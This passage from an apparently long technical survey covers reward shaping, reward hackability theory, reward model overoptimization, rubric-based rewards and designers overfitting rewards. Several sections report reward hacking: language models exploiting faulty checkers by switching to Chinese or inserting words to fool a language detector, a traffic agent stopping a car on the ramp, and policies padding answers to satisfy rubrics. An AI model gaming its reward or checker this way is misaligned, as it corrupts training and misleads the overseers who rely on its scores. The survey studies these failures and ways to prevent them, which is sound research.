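where r is the task reward and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the error for an agent without shaping whose initial estimates were higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both agents adjust their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions the same way if their choice depends only on the differences between estimates, because Φ(s) raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally.

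A poor potential is therefore a poor initial guess. If the potential measures straight-line distance and a wall stands in front of the goal, the agent will head for the wall and must then learn to go around it. Wiewiora points out that when the initial estimates are too low, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. It grows only polynomially when the estimates are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

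Shaping can fail to help even when the potential is perfect. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid and found that the benefit depended entirely on the agent's initial value estimates. If they all start at 0, the best action, whose value is also 0, looks no better than untried actions, so the agent keeps trying those. If they start slightly below 0, the best action's estimate rises above the others as soon as the agent tries it.

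For the same reason, the overall level of the potential affects learning. Adding 100 to the potential of every nonterminal state has the same effect as raising every initial estimate by 100. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the added optimism may make the agent explore for much longer. With γ = 0.99, the addition also lowers the reward for each move between nonterminal states by 1.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict because they assume the same sequence of experiences. It also cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up agents that learn a model of their environment.

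When an attempt ends, the sum of the shaping rewards still includes γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the agent stops. Suppose there is no discount, the potential is 2 next to the exit and 0 elsewhere, and exiting earns a reward of 1. An agent standing next to the exit when time runs out keeps the 2, while one that exits loses the 2 and gets only the 1. To prevent this, the designer has to count the final potential as 0 whenever an attempt ends, including when time runs out.

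In policy gradient methods, the same cancellation turns the potential into a baseline. The return from step t onward changes by −Φ(sₜ), whatever the agent does next, which can reduce noise but leaves the average update unchanged. In GRPO without a discount, the shaping has no effect if the program compares total rewards. All answers in a group begin with the same prompt, so their totals shift by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes the shift. The model would still learn nothing from a group of wrong answers, and any term that gives these answers different totals lacks the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

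### When a reward cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) examines when a designer can safely train on a substitute for the true reward. It calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. If no such pair exists, raising the expected return under the substitute can never lower it under the true reward.

The example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the value of cleaning each room under the true reward and under the substitute.

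| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Substitute | Hackable? | Reversed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The substitute prefers the attic to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The substitute prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

Skalse and colleagues' intuition is that a designer can omit details from a reward function as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. In their example, the designer can safely leave out the kitchen but not two rooms. Ignoring differences in value is safe only while those differences are small.

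The safe cases depend on the robot always cleaning the same rooms. Suppose it can also choose rooms at random, and the substitute reward ignores the kitchen. A policy that cleans only the attic, half of the time, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and the attic 40% of the time, averages 1.4 under the true reward but only 0.4 under the substitute, which now ranks it below the worse policy.

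Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of the best policy and the worst, which two unhackable rewards must have in common. At the start of each attempt, the agent picks the best policy with some probability and otherwise picks the worst. Under each reward, any other policy is as good as one of these mixtures. Suppose a policy is as good as the 30% mixture, which picks the best policy 30% of the time, under the true reward, and as good as the 50% mixture under the substitute. The 40% mixture is then better than that policy under the true reward and worse under the substitute, so the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore match every policy to the same mixture,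 which means they rank all policies identically. The result also holds when the agent is limited to policies that are close to optimal, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness.

Under the theorem, the task reward plus an added term counts as a substitute for the task reward, so it has to rank every policy in the same order as the task reward does. Potential-based shaping preserves this order because it changes all returns by the same amount. Most other terms change the order of at least some policies, however small the term's weight.

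A bonus of 0.005 per move next to the exit, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged, because lingering there forever earns 0.5 and leaving at once earns 1. But wandering off and reaching the exit after 91 moves earns only about 0.4, so an agent that knew only how to linger or wander would learn to linger, even though wandering earns more task reward.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts tiny reversals and excellent policies that the agent would never discover, so a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. How quickly the damage grows with more training is a separate question that researchers have studied mainly with learned rewards. The theorem also does not apply when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, where useful unhackable substitutes always exist. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest limiting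 which policies are possible or how hard the agent optimizes.

Another safeguard is to add the extra terms to the reward only when the answer is correct, as Verma did with the five-part reward for a search agent. But this works only if the checker correctly identifies which answers are correct.

### Checker errors that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested how systematic errors in a checker affect training. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, because an error-free checker can measure true accuracy on this task. Training with that checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. They then made the checker wrongly accept or reject answers that had a certain property, called the trigger.

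Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid what triggered the rejections. In an extreme case, the checker rejected everything written in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can recover this way only if it can avoid the trigger. If a checker rejects every answer to one kind of question, the model cannot learn from those questions at all.

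Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, it was approving nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every group then had the same reward for every answer, and progress stopped. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with an error-free checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing a certain word, accuracy reached 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another.

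The models adopted the style of answer that normally goes with the word, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. One word belonged to ordinary worked solutions, and the other to the code-like answers mentioned earlier, which had arbitrary results.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with the error-free checker. For example, if two of four answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so a trigger that appears only in the two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1. The measure therefore excludes the extra reward from the faulty checker.

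They repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers. The outcome depended mainly on a trigger's conditional advantage and on how often the model produced it before training.

| Trigger before training | Appears in better answers than average | Appears in worse answers than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy plateaus | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger usually spreads, and accuracy plateaus | The trigger usually dies out and has little effect |

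A common trigger spreads because it always earns the full reward. Once every answer contains it, all rewards are equal and learning stops. The model then keeps the accuracy of the style it has adopted, which may be moderate or close to zero. A rare trigger that appears with bad answers disappears because the model learns better ways to answer before it produces the trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

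All of these triggers earned the full reward, so the experiment does not show how much the size of the reward matters. It probably matters, since Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

These results also show that J, which measures how much more often a checker accepts correct answers than wrong ones, can be misleading. A checker whose trigger rarely appears at first has a J close to 1, yet training on it can still end in collapse. Reducing a checker's error rate can also make the trained model worse. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted answers close to the right number to errors on one side, such as answers that were slightly too high. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because training with one-sided errors leads a model to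 consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The study used a simple task and artificial errors, but similar failures occur with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted answers beginning with a stock phrase. After training, 94% of the outputs consisted of such a phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The effect was milder in a study of programming with incomplete unit tests, where the errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

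Occasional use of an accurate checker can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that using the error-free checker on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. This only slowed the collapses, but using the error-free checker on every second step prevented them. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the model learned nothing from those steps, and the remaining steps rewarded only correct answers.

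## Learned rewards and the effect of optimizing them harder

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a summary is clear or advice is wise, so developers use a reward model trained on the judgments of people or of another AI model. Reward models can have billions of parameters, which makes them the most complex kind of reward in common use. Because a reward model is estimated from limited data, it overrates some answers, and an agent trained on it can learn to produce them.

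### Training on comparisons

An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt, a and b, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log P, where P is the chance it gave the answer the annotator picked. If the network gave an answer a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator picked that answer and 1.31 when the annotator picked the other one. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the chances or the loss, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

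### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose four answers are each truly worth 5 points, and the reward model scores them 4.2, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.8. Its errors average zero, but anyone who picks the highest-scoring answer gets the one it overrates by 0.8.

When the answers also differ in quality, the highest score reflects some of each. Let X be the true quality and Z an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with score s:

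E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If both variances are 1, half of any high score is error.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Its true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overestimate and the true quality of the selected answer both grow with the number of answers. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, selection therefore improves true quality by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example by getting worse as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where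 length helps.

### The true reward rises and then falls

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy using best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and separately using reinforcement learning with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. They scored the results with the gold model.

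To measure how far optimization had moved the policy π from the original policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the original policy gave one particular answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 when n is 1,000.

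With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

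Gao and colleagues show their coefficients only in graphs, so the coefficients used here are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the score has fallen back to its starting value. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.8. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.35, the peak moves to about 41 and the gain rises to 2.2.

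Larger reward models had this kind of effect. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

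One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90 compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. But the gold model also makes mistakes. It scored an answer about potholes, found among 30,000 samples, at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves therefore show how a larger reward model scores a policy, which may differ from what people want.

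The usual penalty for moving away from the original model is a multiple of the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also calculate how much retraining the reward model during optimization could help. If k reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score rises by βd log k. With the invented values for reinforcement learning, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0 at the distance where one round peaks. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round, and they did not test it.

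### What later studies confirm and revise

The rise and fall has also appeared in other settings. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with PPO and a different family of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A parabola in d fitted those results about equally well, so the shape of the curve is less certain than the decline.

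Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the designer allows. The argument assumes that the true quality of answers is normally distributed. A policy with a divergence of at most K can then gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Also, M comparisons contain information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Beyond a divergence of about log M, which is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons, further optimization has little to gain and risks exploiting errors.

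Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. This experiment therefore hardly distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. With either form, data has strongly diminishing returns, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40%. The experiment used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so nobody has yet tested the rule on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

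Another way to reduce overoptimization is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score did not decline under either method. With PPO, both methods reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Averaging the scores without a disagreement penalty did not prevent the decline in best-of-n when 25% of the labels were wrong. *Scalable Ensembling* reports that a single network with three output layers does about as well as three full reward models. An ensemble cannot correct errors that all its members share. If they all learned from the same comparisons to overrate long answers, they will agree on scores that are too high.

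### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if extreme errors in the reward model are common enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the original policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^−t (a light tail). A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This change raises the average error by at least 10 in every row of the table.

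| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the error in the learned reward has a heavy tail, the policy can get a given increase in reward while barely diverging from the original policy, by producing outputs with ever rarer and more extreme errors. If the true value has a light tail, its average stays almost the same under such a small divergence. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the output hardly improves.

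This result holds even if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a language model, the larger reward model's scores were roughly normally distributed, which indicates a light tail. Its scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found nothing dangerous. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But no search can cover more than a tiny part of the possible strings, and the tests measured the reward's tail, which is only indirect evidence about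 the error.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit, such as the 0-or-1 reward in RLVR, rules out this failure, but the model can still learn to exploit the checker's errors.

If reward models have light tails, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent, because the features that produce large errors also make answers worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this case with the reward αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality, s is an irrelevant feature that annotators tended to favor, and α is the weight on quality. If α is 0.5, a concise answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.5, while a padded one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 gets 0.75. Optimization then favors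 the padded answer, which is worse, although no error is extreme.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

A more capable agent can find policies that a weaker one misses, including policies that exploit the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine hand-written proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the agent's network, but also varied how long the agent trained, how precise its actions were and how good its observations were.

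In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. To illustrate with invented numbers, if all 20 cars drive at 27 meters per second after the merge, the average speed is 27. If one car stops and the other 19 drive at 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

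With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agent became more capable. In four of those five, it dropped abruptly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. Results from smaller agents would not have predicted the drop. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for trained agents, so a positive correlation does not guarantee safety.

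Some of these results depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which was a failure only for a patient who puts cost first.

Gao and colleagues found no such effect of capability. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. But they tested only two sizes, and both policies were language models with extensive prior training, while Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. The abrupt drops are therefore a reason to test each new size of agent, but they don't show that every larger agent exploits its reward more.

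### A geometric explanation and a stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise before it falls. Suppose a robot has six hours to clean rooms, which take two hours each, and wipe tables, which take one. The designer cares only about rooms, but the proxy gives one point for each room or table. Each plan has a position on a graph with rooms on one axis and tables on the other. The true reward increases fastest along the rooms axis and the proxy increases fastest along the diagonal, so the angle between these directions is 45 degrees.

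| Plan | Hours used | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 room, 1 table | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 rooms, 2 tables | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| No rooms, 6 tables | 6 | 6 | 0 |

While the robot has time left, it moves along the diagonal and both rewards rise. Once it reaches the six-hour limit, it can raise the proxy only by moving along that limit, giving up one room for every two tables it adds.

The general version describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise while the policy is inside the solid. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the true reward may then fall. This is more likely when the angle is larger.

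A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can stop in time. The rule is to stop before the first step on which the proxy gains less than

sin θ · ‖R₁‖

per unit of distance, where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the arrow that represents the proxy. In the example, this length is √2 and the threshold is 1. The step to two rooms and two tables gains 1.41 points per unit of distance. The next step would gain only 0.45, so training stops with two clean rooms. But if the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.37 and the robot would end up cleaning no rooms.

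Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented all of these drops, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. The rule also requires measuring the frequencies of all actions, which is impractical for a language model.

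### Rewards with many criteria

A rubric is an explicit alternative to a single learned score. It lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a plain correctness check is a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics therefore allow a fairly direct test of whether a more complex reward is better.

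More criteria can make a judge more accurate. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a judge of generated images agreed with human preferences 69.8% of the time with one criterion and 74.4% with 20. This experiment did not train a policy, so nothing could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When *RubricRL* (2025) trained an image generator, the overall score rose as the number of criteria increased from four to ten, then fell slightly at twelve.

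*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the best rubric size depends on the task. Rubrics with 40 to 50 constraints did best on two of three search benchmarks, while those with five to eight did best on all three tests of expert knowledge. Rubrics with 15 to 25 constraints did worse than the smallest ones on five of the six tests and tied with them on the sixth.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions and checked the judge's decisions with three stronger models. In the medical runs with a weak judge, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria newly marked as met early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The increase was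 similar for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with that judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalized errors or padding. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

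*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the criteria. Under a sum, a medical answer that fails to send the patient to hospital can make up the lost points with easy ones, such as those for a reminder to drink water. The proposed method, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. It also adds conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage measures how well answers meet detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness measures how well they meet separate criteria written by physicians.

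| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the number of criteria cannot explain the whole loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. ProRubric still left the model well below its starting point. The harm did not appear everywhere; in writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained on the sum.

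*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the sum, in this case with a statistical model that estimates an answer's quality from the pattern of criteria it meets. This raised scores on hard medical and science criteria by 2.8 to 5.6 points.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still sums the criteria but leaves out a random 30% to 50% of them at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, a stronger judge's score late in training averaged 57.4% with half of the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% with the full rubric. But the full-rubric run had peaked at 67.5% around step 200 of 600, so stopping it there would have been better than training longer with dropout.

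It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training reward keeps rising and repeated checks by a stronger judge are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program calculates how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. A shrinking difference means the model has learned to write as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' score peaked.

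## How designers overfit a reward by trial and error

Designers rarely get a reward right the first time, so they train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A designer who chooses between rewards by comparing their results can end up fitting noise.

Suppose eight rewards each lead to the same average success rate, 50%. Single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, because the random seed determines the agent's starting parameters and which actions it tries. The designer trains one agent per reward and keeps the reward with the best result. The highest of eight normally distributed results is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 64%, 14 points above its true average. With 40 candidates, the overestimate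 would be 22 points. With eight, averaging five runs per reward reduces the overestimate to about 6 points. Training the winner again with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

If the rewards also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. That fraction equals the share of the variance that comes from quality, as it does for the highest-scoring answer under a reward model. If the rewards' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points and the seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 10, only a fifth of the winner's lead will remain when the agents are retrained with new seeds.

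Testing with new seeds doesn't catch every mistake of this kind, because a reward can be truly better with the algorithm and settings the designer used but worse with others. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting.

### Rankings that change with the settings

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in their gridworld with food and water, where the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. On each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to drink before it can eat again. A reward function is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1, dropped some reward functions that clearly reward the wrong behavior, and kept 5,196.

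They used Q-learning to train ten agents with each reward for 2,000 attempts, and ranked the rewards by the total task metric over training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12, so, ignoring ties, two settings put a pair of rewards in the same order only 52% to 56% of the time.

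One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained with this reward spent about 94,000 steps fed when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. The agent's initial estimates of each action's value may explain the difference. A penalty of −1 on every step adds up to −5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and to −100 at 0.99. If the estimates start near 0, the agent with the 0.99 discount factor greatly overestimates every action it has not tried and takes far longer to correct the error.

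The best reward also changed with the discount factor. At 0.99, it was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was fed, regardless of thirst, which is the task metric on a different scale. At 0.5, the best reward also distinguished thirsty from not thirsty. Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, again with 1,000 runs each. The setting's own best reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

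To compare algorithms, they trained agents on 107 rewards that human experts had written, using Q-learning, DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks), and two policy gradient methods, PPO and A2C. Kendall's tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 and was highest between PPO and A2C. For both of these methods, the best of the 107 rewards was the unmodified task metric.

Seed noise in these rankings lowers the correlations. Even two batches of runs with identical settings would rank the rewards somewhat differently, and the main results don't show by how much. As a rough estimate, if scores are normally distributed, noise would have to make up about 80% of the variance in the ten-run averages to reduce perfect agreement to a tau of 0.12. The comparisons with 1,000 runs are therefore better evidence of overfitting than the correlations.

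The selection effect is visible in the paper's results. The reward with the largest difference between DDQN and A2C kept agents fed for 232,055 steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the reported intervals are centered on about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but shrank by nearly half.

### Thirty experts and one gridworld

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could in the same gridworld. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and those who trained the ten best agents earned a bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and all but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

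To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues used every reward the participants had tried to train standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, in place of the participants' own algorithms and settings. They assessed the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for about 138,000 steps and submitted one that kept them fed for about 1,000.

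Most differences may have been much smaller. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 steps over 5,000 attempts, or an average of four of the 200 steps in each attempt. With about three discarded rewards and three algorithms, a typical participant had about nine chances to cross it, so lucky random seeds may have inflated the 68%.

Separately, 16 of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in some layouts. Booth and colleagues found this by computing the best policy under each reward, so poor training cannot be the cause. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behavior, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

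One participant's reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These numbers look sensible, and they work when the water is three steps from the food. An agent that walks to the food, eats for about ten steps until it gets thirsty, and walks back earns

3 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 ≈ 11.4

If the agent stays at the water and drinks for those 16 steps, it earns only 8. When the distance is nine steps, the trip takes 28 steps and earns about 14.1, while staying at the water earns 14. The agent also has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

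Most of the experts (83%) set their rewards this way, by judging how good each state is in itself. But the agent maximizes its total reward over time, so a mediocre state that it can stay in may yield more than a good state that takes many steps to reach. Only 30% of the experts mentioned this. One was the designer of the reward above, who said during the session that the agent might prefer to collect rewards at the water, but submitted the reward anyway. Unlike overfitting, this error does not depend on the algorithm, so a better algorithm would only learn to collect rewards at the water sooner.

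The study covers one small gridworld with a known task metric, so it doesn't show how often designers overfit rewards for robots or language models. Overfitting would matter most in research that compares algorithms. If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then remove a component of that algorithm, performance may drop only because the reward was tuned for the full version. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards, one that specifies the task and one that designers may tune as a setting of the algorithm.

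### Published rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, suggests that such problems are common in published work. It reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. Eight of the ten teams described how they had designed their reward, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an attempt, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine teams for the missing details.

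They propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, such as staying in the lane's center, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
| Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better, but it has the lower return |
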